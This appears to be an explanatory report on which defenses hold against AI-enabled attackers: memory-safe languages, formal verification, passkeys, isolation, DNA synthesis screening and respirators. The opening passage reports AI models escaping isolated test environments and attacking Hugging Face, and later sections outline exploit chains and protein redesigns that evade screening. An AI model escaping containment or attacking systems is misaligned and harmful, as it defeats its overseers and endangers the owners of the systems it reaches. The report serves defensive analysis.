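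The paper concludes from this that AI-driven attacks are inevitable. Its final premise is that only AI agents capable of attacking can predict such attacks at the necessary scale, because human testers are too few and too slow.

That last premise is the weakest, because the paper deals mostly with restrictions on AI models. It does not show that defenders must predict an attack even when they could limit the damage from any break-in instead. Prediction matters more for an old system that its owner can neither isolate nor replace.

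Training agents to hack also creates the capability that the paper warns about. The paper proposes keeping these agents in isolated, audited test networks and releasing them in stages according to their measured ability. Separate defensive agents would learn from the attackers' records how to find and repair flaws, and only the defensive agents would be widely available. The paper concedes that limiting attack skills to responsible users is a significant challenge, and suggests strict access controls. But it also argues earlier that access controls fail when models leak or others copy them, and it does not explain why they would work better for an agent built to attack.

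Isolation has since failed. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped an isolated test environment, and CSIS reports that other advanced models have escaped during hacking evaluations.

Supporters can reply that attackers will get the capability anyway. This is a good reason to let red teams use existing models, which adds little danger if the tests are well contained. It is a weaker reason to train a model that is better at attacking than any existing one, because a leak could give criminals the capability years before they would have developed it themselves.

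## Which computer security measures hold whatever the attacker's AI can do?

Some security measures block a step that an attack depends on, and they work equally well against a stronger attacker as long as certain assumptions hold. Most of them existed before Mythos Preview. Patches and detectors of AI output, by contrast, have to keep up with attackers, because patches protect only against flaws that defenders have found and detectors need samples from each new generator.

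### Friction and hard barriers

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues distinguished friction, which makes an attack slow or tedious, from hard barriers, which make one step of an attack impossible while stated assumptions hold. They warned that friction may become much weaker because a model gets through tedious work quickly. Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack, which used to take an expert a long time.

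A security measure is friction if an attacker with unlimited patience would get past it. For instance, many companies sell programs without the readable source code, and outsiders once needed rare skills to work out what such a program did. Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from the finished program and search it for flaws, so keeping the source code secret now offers less protection.

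Making an attacker guess a number can be friction or a hard barrier, depending on how many values are possible. One attack on the operating system FreeBSD required a value with about 4.3 billion possibilities. At a thousand guesses a second, an attacker could try them all in 50 days. Mythos Preview found a shortcut, because some servers reveal the information needed to work out the value. Trying every 128-bit encryption key would take about 11 trillion years, even at a billion billion guesses a second, so the key is a hard barrier unless someone steals it or finds a mathematical shortcut.

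Carlini and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers in operating systems. The first, KASLR, puts the kernel at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to find it. This works only if nothing reveals the location, and Mythos Preview got past it by first using a second flaw to read the location. The second, W^X, lets a program write to an area of memory or run code from it, but never both. This stops attackers from running code they have inserted, but they can often get the same result by combining pieces of code already on the machine, as Mythos Preview did on FreeBSD. A hard barrier is useful only if its assumptions are likely to hold and attackers cannot easily do without the step it blocks.

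### Memory-safe languages

Programs written in C and C++ manage their own memory, and small mistakes can let an attacker take control. The FreeBSD program had room for 96 bytes of incoming data but accepted up to 400, and the excess overwrote neighboring memory. Another common mistake is to keep using memory after releasing it, when it may hold data an attacker put there.

A memory-safe language rules out both mistakes. In Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into a program, rejects code that could use memory after releasing it. A running program stops if it tries to write past the end of a list. An attacker might still crash the program but could not take it over through either mistake, even with a much better model.

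This protection depends on the compiler and on any code that the language does not check. Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe" when they need direct access to memory, for example to control hardware. Many Rust programs also call older libraries written in C.

Google has used Rust in Android for several years. Android's memory safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent in 2019 to less than 20 percent in 2025.

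The difference per line of code is much larger. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but even five or six flaws would leave the rate for Rust almost a thousand times lower. Part of the gap may exist because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code.

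Google caught that one flaw, in a program that reads image files, before release. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, would also have made the flaw impossible to exploit, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with guard areas that no program may touch. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe sections, and Vander Stoep reports that even these have fewer flaws than the same amount of C or C++.

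Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in Rust and leaving old code alone. Older code tends to have fewer vulnerabilities, because people have had years to find and fix them, so new code was the better place to start. That reasoning may be weaker now that AI models find flaws that people missed for decades, including the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, so old code that handles data from the internet may be worth replacing too.

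A company can replace the most exposed part of its code first. The modem in a phone runs tens of megabytes of mostly secret C and C++ code, and Google's researchers have found more than two dozen vulnerabilities in the type of modem used in Pixel phones. That is too much code to rewrite soon, so in the Pixel 10 Google replaced only the part that reads replies from the internet's address system, according to Jacobs in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*. Google used an existing Rust library, which added about 371 kilobytes.

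A C program can also be hard to attack if people have examined it carefully enough. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed, but the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Few C programs get as much attention as curl, however.

### The flaws that memory safety leaves

The public CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard give a rough idea of how many flaws a memory-safe language would prevent. The list had 95 entries on November 2, 2026. The table counts each entry once, under the bug class Anthropic assigned to it. Memory errors are out-of-bounds writes, out-of-bounds reads and uses of memory after its release.

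| Type of flaw | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the reserved memory | 45 | 47% |
| Using memory after releasing it | 15 | 16% |
| Reading outside the reserved memory | 5 | 5% |
| **All memory errors** | **65** | **68%** |
| Logic errors, such as missing security checks | 25 | 26% |
| Endless loops or recursion | 2 | 2% |
| Unclear | 3 | 3% |

The unclear entries are two arithmetic errors and one that Anthropic classed as "other", although its title describes a memory error. Four findings have two CVEs each. If each finding is counted once, 61 of the 91 are memory errors, or 67 percent.

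A memory-safe language would not have prevented quite all of the 65. One is in Firecracker, a Rust program that runs virtual machines (simulated computers that share one real machine). It may be the flaw that Carlini and colleagues described in April without naming the program. They explained that such programs cannot avoid unsafe code because they have to work directly with the hardware's memory. Another entry, in the network monitor Suricata, also points to a file of Rust code.

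The logic errors include a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. Before a program trusts a website, it checks the site's certificate, a digitally signed statement of who runs the site. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates for any site. The code handled memory correctly but accepted signatures it should have rejected, so an exact translation into Rust would accept them too. A similar flaw in wolfSSL's code for another type of signature let attackers forge a signature by setting both of its numbers to zero.

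In wolfSSL, the logic errors were also more serious. Of the library's 13 entries on the list, all six memory errors are rated low or medium, while six of the other seven are rated high or critical.

These shares do not describe software in general. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because an automated tool can confirm them, and the list includes only flaws already public. Logic errors are harder to find automatically because they don't make the program crash or do anything else obviously forbidden. Mythos Preview can recognize many of them, for example by working out that a login page should admit only authorized users. As searches for logic errors improve, memory safety will probably prevent a smaller share of the flaws that attackers find.

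### Formal verification

Formal verification can also rule out logic errors, because it proves that a program matches its specification, an exact mathematical description of what the program should do. The proof covers every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Another program then checks the proof.

The best-known example is the seL4 microkernel. A kernel has full control of the machine, so a microkernel keeps as little code as possible in the kernel and runs everything else, such as file systems and device drivers, as separate programs with fewer powers. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), proofs show that the C code does what the specification requires and that the finished program matches the C code, so engineers need not trust the compiler. Further proofs show that seL4 can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without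 permission, or from using up its memory. An attacker cannot take over seL4 with a buffer overflow like the one in FreeBSD, however capable their model is, unless one of the proofs' assumptions is false.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. Engineers have to trust about 340 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware must work as specified, and no other device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The proofs do not cover timing channels, through which a program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. They also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, according to Heiser, and seL4's website warns that some properties have proofs only for certain types of processor.

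Attackers can look for mistakes in all of these places, but defenders have far less to check than in an ordinary operating system. The unproved code is about 1,540 lines long, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines.

A proof also doesn't correct a bad specification. If engineers forget to specify that a signature of two zeros is invalid, a verified program may accept it. A verified kernel doesn't make the programs running on it correct either. In a talk listed by seL4 (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that a system can be unpredictable even when every component behaves as proven.

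There is some practical evidence for seL4. At a hacker conference in 2021, DARPA invited participants to take over a drone that used it, and nobody succeeded. But that was one event, and the attackers were people working without today's AI models.

### Phishing-resistant login

Many break-ins happen because the attacker persuades someone to type a password into a fake website, which requires no software flaw. Also requiring a code sent by text message helps only a little, because the fake site can ask for the code too and pass it on to the real site within seconds.

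A passkey prevents this because the user has no secret to type. When someone sets one up with their bank, their device creates two linked numbers, called keys. The bank receives the public key, and the private key stays on the device or in the user's password manager. At each login:

1. The bank's website sends the browser a new random number.
2. The browser tells the device which web address it is connected to.
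3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
4. If it finds one and the user approves, it signs the random number together with a record of the address.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

On a fake site the third step fails, because the device has no passkey for that address. The attacker could forward the bank's random number to the victim, but the bank would reject any resulting signature because it would include the fake address. The device compares addresses exactly, so the fake page's resemblance to the real one makes no difference.

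This works only if the browser and the device are free of malware and the browser correctly recognizes the real site. That recognition depends on certificate checks like the one that failed in wolfSSL, though the main browsers use other libraries. Someone who steals the record that keeps a user logged in does not need the passkey.

Passkeys protect an account only if there is no easier way into it, and this is usually the weakest assumption. Many companies let customers who lose their phone log in with a password or call a help desk. An attacker with a cloned voice can call the same help desk and ask for a reset. To get the full benefit of passkeys, a company has to make account recovery equally strict, for instance by requiring a second registered device or an in-person visit. Passkeys also don't protect a customer who logs in to the real bank and sends money to a fraudster.

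### Isolation and least privilege

Isolation limits the damage when another defense fails. It separates the parts of a system so that an attacker who takes over one cannot reach the others. Under the related rule of least privilege, each program or person gets only the access their work requires.

In seL4, a program needs a token called a capability (unrelated to AI capabilities) for each piece of memory or communication channel it uses, and the kernel refuses any request without one. Heiser describes a design for a shop's payment terminal in which each component runs separately, and most have fewer than 500 lines of code. The graphics driver comes from Linux and is much larger, so it runs inside its own virtual machine. If an attacker takes over the driver, the kernel keeps them out of the rest of the terminal.

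If a hospital's 1,000 machines can all communicate freely, one infected laptop puts all of them at risk. Dividing the network into 50 equal groups means the laptop directly threatens only the 19 other machines in its group. The benefit disappears if a single administrator's password opens every group, or if staff have added connections over the years and forgotten about them. AI agents can try every connection quickly, so the hospital has to find and remove the unnecessary ones before an attacker finds them.

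An attacker on the internet cannot send anything to a system with no network connection, but someone can still carry malicious software in. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges that were not connected to the internet, probably after someone brought it in on a USB drive. Offline systems can also miss security updates, which can leave them more vulnerable to an infected drive. Many systems, such as a bank's website, have to be online to be useful.

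### Did the barriers fail, or their assumptions?

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to attack several well-protected systems. The results show which assumptions tend to fail.

On FreeBSD, the model gained complete control of a server over the internet through a 17-year-old flaw. Two common protections were missing, so the model did not have to defeat them. FreeBSD did not place its kernel at a random location. The compiler had added an overflow check only to functions that handled certain kinds of data, and the faulty function was not one of them. A stricter compiler setting would have added the check. But Carlini and colleagues might have assumed from the source code that the check was there, and they noticed it was missing only because the model had tried to write an exploit. Attack tools can therefore help defenders find gaps in protections that do not themselves use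 AI.

The Linux kernel held up better against attacks from outside. After several thousand scans, the model had found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but the kernel's layers of defense kept it from exploiting any of them remotely. It did take full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account in nearly a dozen cases, by combining two to four flaws each time. Several of the kernel's defenses were designed on the assumption that an attacker has only one flaw. It is unclear how much of the remote protection made attacks harder but not impossible, so a stronger model might get through.

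In web browsers, the assumption that failed was that the isolation had no flaws. Browsers run code from websites in a sandbox to keep it away from the rest of the computer. The researchers and the model combined several flaws into a web page that, when visited, escaped the sandbox and could write to the operating system's kernel. A sandbox is a hard barrier only if the code that enforces it is correct, and a browser's sandbox depends on a lot of code.

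The flaws in encryption libraries were also mistakes in the software, and the model did not break the underlying mathematics. The mistake in the virtual machine program was in the unsafe code, and the model could not turn it into a working exploit.

None of these attacks broke a hard barrier whose assumptions held. That is partly true by definition, since a successful attack means that some assumption was false. Defenders therefore need barriers whose assumptions are few and easy to check. For example, it is easier to review 1,540 lines of seL4 than all the code that enforces a browser's sandbox.

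### Why these measures are not universal

Formal verification takes a lot of work. According to Heiser, the first correctness proof for seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. The engineers wrote 200,000 lines of proof, and the total has since grown to more than a million. The software consultancy Tweag (2026) observes that most software teams have concluded that formal methods would not be worth the cost.

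Verification effort also grows with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grows in proportion to the code, a program ten times as long as seL4 would take about 1,100 person-years. Dividing it into ten independent modules could reduce that to 110, though Heiser considers this kind of estimate very optimistic because the modules also have to work together. Verification is therefore more practical for systems that isolation has already split into small parts.

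Building a product on seL4 is hard even though its proof is finished. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser writes that designing a good system around it takes rare expertise. Most successful projects either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Newer operating systems built on seL4 are making this easier, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since 2024. But regulators hesitate to require formal verification because few suppliers offer it, and without a requirement, suppliers hesitate to invest.

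Memory-safe languages have become much easier to adopt, at least for new code. For medium and large changes to Android, developers had to withdraw Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code. Reviews of Rust code also took about 25 percent less time, according to Vander Stoep. These are Google's own figures, and Google did not assign work to each language at random, though many of the developers wrote both. The main remaining difficulty is replacing old code, which requires companies to retrain staff and repeat testing.

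Passkeys and isolation cost less to build but inconvenience people. Customers lose their phones, and a company that makes account recovery stricter will lock some of them out. Dividing a network can interrupt a service that relied on an undocumented connection.

### Does AI make them affordable?

AI has made rewriting code much faster. In July 2026, the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, used AI to port 535,496 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, so it has an interest in the result. The speed is also poor evidence of the new version's security. A port can copy the logic errors of the original, and a model that translates line by line may put much of the code in unsafe sections to get it to compile. Developers need good tests to find out whether the two versions behave alike, and many old programs have few tests.

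Such a port could still change the timetable. In the earlier example, a software company that waited for the new model had only two months for a rewrite that takes three years by hand. If it could port its product as fast as Bun's developers did, it would have about seven weeks left for testing.

A model can do the rewriting without being good at attacking. Claude Opus 4.6 was already a capable programmer, yet it failed almost every time to write exploits on its own. But Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking. If companies wait for a better programming model, attackers may have a better hacking model by then.

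AI is also getting better at writing proofs. A language model combined with standard proof tools can prove up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. But engineers had already divided the seL4 proof into these theorems, which is a large part of the work, and the proof is incomplete until someone proves the remaining theorems. Similarly, in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the AI coding tool Claude Code completed many difficult steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project.

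AI is better suited to writing proofs than patches, because a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. A person still has to check that the specification is right, since a model could otherwise produce a valid proof by weakening what it has to prove. Reading a specification takes much less time than writing the proof, so expert reviewers could cover more software than they do now.

Reducing the work that proofs require would not soon make it possible to verify very large programs. If effort grows with the square of a program's size, a tenfold reduction in work lets the same team verify a program only about three times as long. The 11 person-years spent verifying seL4's 8,500 lines would then be enough for about 27,000. A hundredfold reduction would raise that to 85,000 lines, still a tiny fraction of a mainstream operating system. For the next few years, verification will probably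 remain most useful for small, critical components such as kernels and encryption libraries.

AI does less to speed up the deployment of passkeys and network isolation, because most of the time goes into getting customers to register a second device or finding out which connections a hospital's staff use. A better model won't shorten that work much, so organizations gain little by waiting for one.

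## Can controls on DNA synthesis be prepared without the AI they guard against?

Making a virus, unlike copying software, requires physical material. One source is synthetic DNA, which companies build to order from a sequence the customer supplies. Researchers can now assemble the pieces into genes and even the whole genomes of bacteria and viruses, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Suppliers can check each order before they fill it. Most of this checking requires no AI, but AI tools for designing proteins can undermine one part of it.

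### What a supplier checks

A customer sends the supplier a DNA sequence, and the supplier's software looks for the closest match in a database of known sequences. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, the software flags the order if that match is a "sequence of concern", a label that depends mainly on which organism the sequence comes from. Otherwise the supplier can clear the order.

When the software flags an order, staff look into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Jason Gammack, an executive at one of these companies. Staff don't refuse every flagged order, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus.

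An open-weight model might explain how to make a pathogen, but its user would still have to get the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material. A supplier can turn down an order without knowing whether the customer's plan came from an AI model or a textbook.

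But screening does not cover every route to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in the *Science* report that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch.

### The parts that need no AI

Screening combines several measures, and only some of them depend on AI.

| Part of the control | Stage that needs AI | Result |
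|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to screen | None | Independent |
| Checking who the customer is | None | Independent |
| Keeping records and reporting suspicious orders | None | Independent |
| Comparing orders with known sequences | None | Independent |
| Recognizing AI-redesigned versions of listed proteins | Testing, updates | Dependent |
| Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does | Design, testing, operation, updates | Dependent |

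A government can write a screening law without any AI model, and a supplier can call a customer's institution to confirm that the customer works at a real laboratory. If screening software misses a dangerous sequence and investigators learn of the danger later, they can use order records to look up who ordered it.

Governments could have required all of this long ago. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the purchase properly. That year, a US government advisory board recommended focusing on the point where customers order synthetic DNA. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, adopted voluntary standards in 2009, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a program to detect AI-enabled pathogens. Mehta and Hopkins recount that the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and did not update it for more than a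 decade. It waited until 2024 to tell researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen.

The delay had more to do with commercial incentives than with technology. Screening costs money and slows some orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from one that doesn't. Gammack calls the voluntary system largely an honor system and wants Congress to replace it. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

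### When AI redesigns a listed protein

Comparing sequences works well for threats that resemble known ones. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the developers of several screening tools a test set without telling them which sequences were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that all the tools flagged more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern and had an overall accuracy above 97 percent.

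That test covered baseline screening. Many dangerous sequences are instructions for making a protein, such as a toxin, and AI design tools can propose a protein with an unfamiliar sequence that may still do the same job. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in October, examines how well screening software detects such proteins. A team led by Microsoft researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies, using open-source AI tools to produce variants of proteins of concern and running them through the software that suppliers use.

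Thousands of variants passed undetected. The team then deployed updates to the software, and *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's summary of the work, reports that they greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep working like the originals. The software still missed some variants, and the researchers relied on computer predictions to judge which ones might work. A later laboratory study checked such predictions using harmless proteins. It suggested that the design tools it tested may not be able to produce proteins that both work and differ enough from the originals to get past the updated software.

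In a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether the updated software would still recognize redesigned sequences in shorter pieces. They divided 5,505 redesigned and natural sequences of concern into about 700,000 pieces of different lengths, and added pieces of 1,036 harmless sequences to measure false alarms. Without further changes, two of the four tools reliably detected the dangerous sequences from pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed many of the dangerous sequences and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

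The researchers scored each tool on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With pieces of 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software still matters a good deal. The test started with sequences that at least three of the four tools had caught at full length. It therefore shows that dividing a recognizable sequence rarely hides it, but provides little evidence about sequences that the software had missed when they were whole.

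Defenders had no head start here because the design tools were open source. The Microsoft researchers wrote a first technical report on the problem in October 2023, two years before the *Science* paper. They seem to have found the weakness before anyone exploited it, but attackers could have looked for it during those two years. The developer of a new design tool could give screening companies a head start by letting them test it before release.

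### What the updated software may miss next

Current screening software would fail if AI tools could design working proteins that barely resemble any known protein. Wittmann and colleagues found that today's tools mostly cannot do this, but expect them to improve. Screening software would then have to predict what a sequence does instead of looking for a similar sequence on a list. Researchers have begun to build such software, but none of it is ready for suppliers to use. It is unclear whether a piece of 50 nucleotides contains enough information for such a prediction, so suppliers may need to consider the rest of the order and what they know about the customer.

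*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that fixing these weaknesses will probably require the same kind of AI that causes them. If so, defenders cannot finish this part of screening in advance. They can still fund the work, agree on how to share dangerous test data, and arrange for suppliers to install updates quickly. Wittmann and colleagues already keep their test data off the public internet, and researchers must apply for access through IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva.

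Forecasts have been unreliable here too. In April 2025 the US National Academies reported that AI tools could not design a virus capable of replicating itself. By September, researchers had published working AI-generated genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, according to *ADAPT*. Existing screening software could still detect those genomes because they were similar enough to the natural virus.

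The funder Sentinel Bio has also become more cautious about screening. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates, and that because of newer laboratory methods, it is no longer enough for suppliers to check only gene-length orders. Sentinel still backs screening but says it would give this work lower priority if screening became much less robust.

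### Where the rules stand in December 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with NIST-verified software, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

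The policy does not apply to privately funded customers. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress. A Senate bill introduced in January would require all gene synthesis companies, including those with only private customers, to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A similar bill is before the House, and NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine the two early next year.

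Europe has no binding rule yet. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union. Member states would audit the companies and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The United Kingdom's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and say they follow its standards.

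American rules can still influence foreign companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to meet US requirements to sell to them. The effect will be weaker while those requirements cover only federally funded buyers.

Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are harder to control because no outside supplier sees the order. The new US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that verified screening software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gronvall noted that the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use but doesn't require them to. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. Manufacturers could have built in such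 a lock before AI design tools existed, and every machine they sell without one adds to the number left unsecured.

Little public evidence shows how well suppliers comply. Mehta and Hopkins report that most large suppliers were screening by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent. The old US framework relied on suppliers to certify themselves. Under the new policy, NIST will red-team suppliers and their software. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

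### How much partial coverage achieves

Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry meets those targets, some dangerous orders will get through, so it matters what happens to the ones that companies catch.

Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and that their software flags 90 percent of dangerous ones. A dangerous order sent to a random supplier then has a 72 percent chance of being flagged. If a customer tries three suppliers, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one misses the order and a 98 percent chance that at least one flags it. If suppliers only refuse flagged orders, the customer can keep trying. If suppliers also report those orders, the police will probably hear about the customer, perhaps in time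 to stop them.

These figures assume that the three suppliers' chances of flagging the order are independent, but suppliers that use the same software will tend to miss the same sequences. The customer may also know which companies don't screen and order from one of them, so Monrad and colleagues want policies and public disclosures to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. Sentinel is looking for better ways to pass warnings to law enforcement, and that work can start before AI design tools improve further.

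Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the US policy to make misuse harder, but he worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide minimum and customers who split a purchase among several suppliers. Better sequence-screening software won't fully solve this, because each supplier sees only its own orders. Pooled records could help if suppliers and governments agree on how to share them without exposing legitimate customers' research.

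### Would a novice with AI need stopping?

Screening matters most if people who obtain dangerous DNA could use it. The best experiment on that question is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off.

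The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

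AI may still have helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants grew cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without AI, and people with AI tended to get further through each task even when they did not finish. After the trial, the researchers combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

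So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete them. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is also a poor guide to the models of December 2026. For most of the trial, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for about the last dozen of the 39 sessions. According to METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but participants in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

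One explanation is that laboratory work requires practical skills that people learn by watching and doing, and a better chatbot might not help much with those. But SecureBio and RAND examined the conversations and concluded that the models' frequent incorrect advice was also an obstacle, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Mistakes were especially common when participants asked the models to analyze DNA sequences or choose materials. Newer models can correct these mistakes even if users' laboratory skills don't improve, so the low success rate in 2025 may not last.

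The trial did not test DNA screening, because participants chose materials from a stocked laboratory and the researchers supplied the DNA. About 94 percent of the participants still failed. In 2025, lack of skill would therefore have stopped most novices even if every supplier had filled their orders, and screening was mainly a barrier to people who already had training. Esvelt expects screening to be useful against skilled people working alone. If AI makes laboratory work easier, getting the DNA will become the main obstacle for more people, and the gaps in screening will matter more.

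Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one.

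## Which protections work against a pathogen nobody has seen?

DNA screening will miss some dangerous orders and does nothing about natural outbreaks. A vaccine works against one pathogen or a few close relatives, so nobody can finish it before the pathogen is known. Other protections are pathogen-agnostic, meaning they act on how an infection spreads, whichever organism causes it. A mask that filters airborne particles will also filter out a virus nobody has identified. Governments can buy such protections years ahead, without having the pathogen or an AI model that could help design it.

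These protections still have to match how the pathogen spreads. Clean air helps against influenza but does little against Ebola, which spreads through body fluids. Nurses treating Ebola patients need gloves, gowns and isolation wards.

### Respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face so the wearer breathes through a filter. A good seal often matters more than a better filter. If the filter stops 99 percent of particles but a tenth of the air leaks in around the edges, the wearer breathes in about 11 percent of the particles. Halving the leak would reduce that to about 6 percent, while a perfect filter would reduce it only to 10 percent.

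Most hospitals use disposable respirators, often called N95s. Reusable respirators have a flexible rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports that they seal better than disposables, which people often wear incorrectly, and that a single reusable respirator can replace hundreds of single-use masks. That would help in a pandemic, when every country tries to buy from the same few factories.

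In *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), the center recommended that the US government start by buying 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, or $50 each. At that price, equipping 20 million essential workers would cost $1 billion, not including spare filters and training. But the center's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk in Emergencies* (2025) reported that the national stockpile consisted mostly of foreign-made disposable respirators. Factories can take months to increase supply in an emergency. The government does not appear to have announced a large purchase of reusable respirators since then.

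Few people use reusable respirators outside emergencies. In 2018, a National Academies committee could identify only two US health institutions that relied mainly on them, according to Infection Control Today. The National Academies listed comfort, cleaning, storage and fit testing (checking that a respirator seals on a particular face) among the difficulties. A hospital that first uses these respirators during an outbreak will face all of these difficulties at once.

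Routine use of reusable respirators would solve part of the problem, because staff would already have one that fits and know how to clean it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes a workplace safety rule on emergency caches and a federal campaign to encourage use in normal times. Power plants and waterworks seem easier places to start than a whole health system, since far fewer people would need to be fitted.

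### Cleaning the air

People with a respiratory infection breathe out particles that can stay in the air for hours. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, filtration removes the particles, and ultraviolet light damages the viruses in them so they can no longer infect anyone. Engineers can compare all three by how many room volumes of clean air each supplies per hour.

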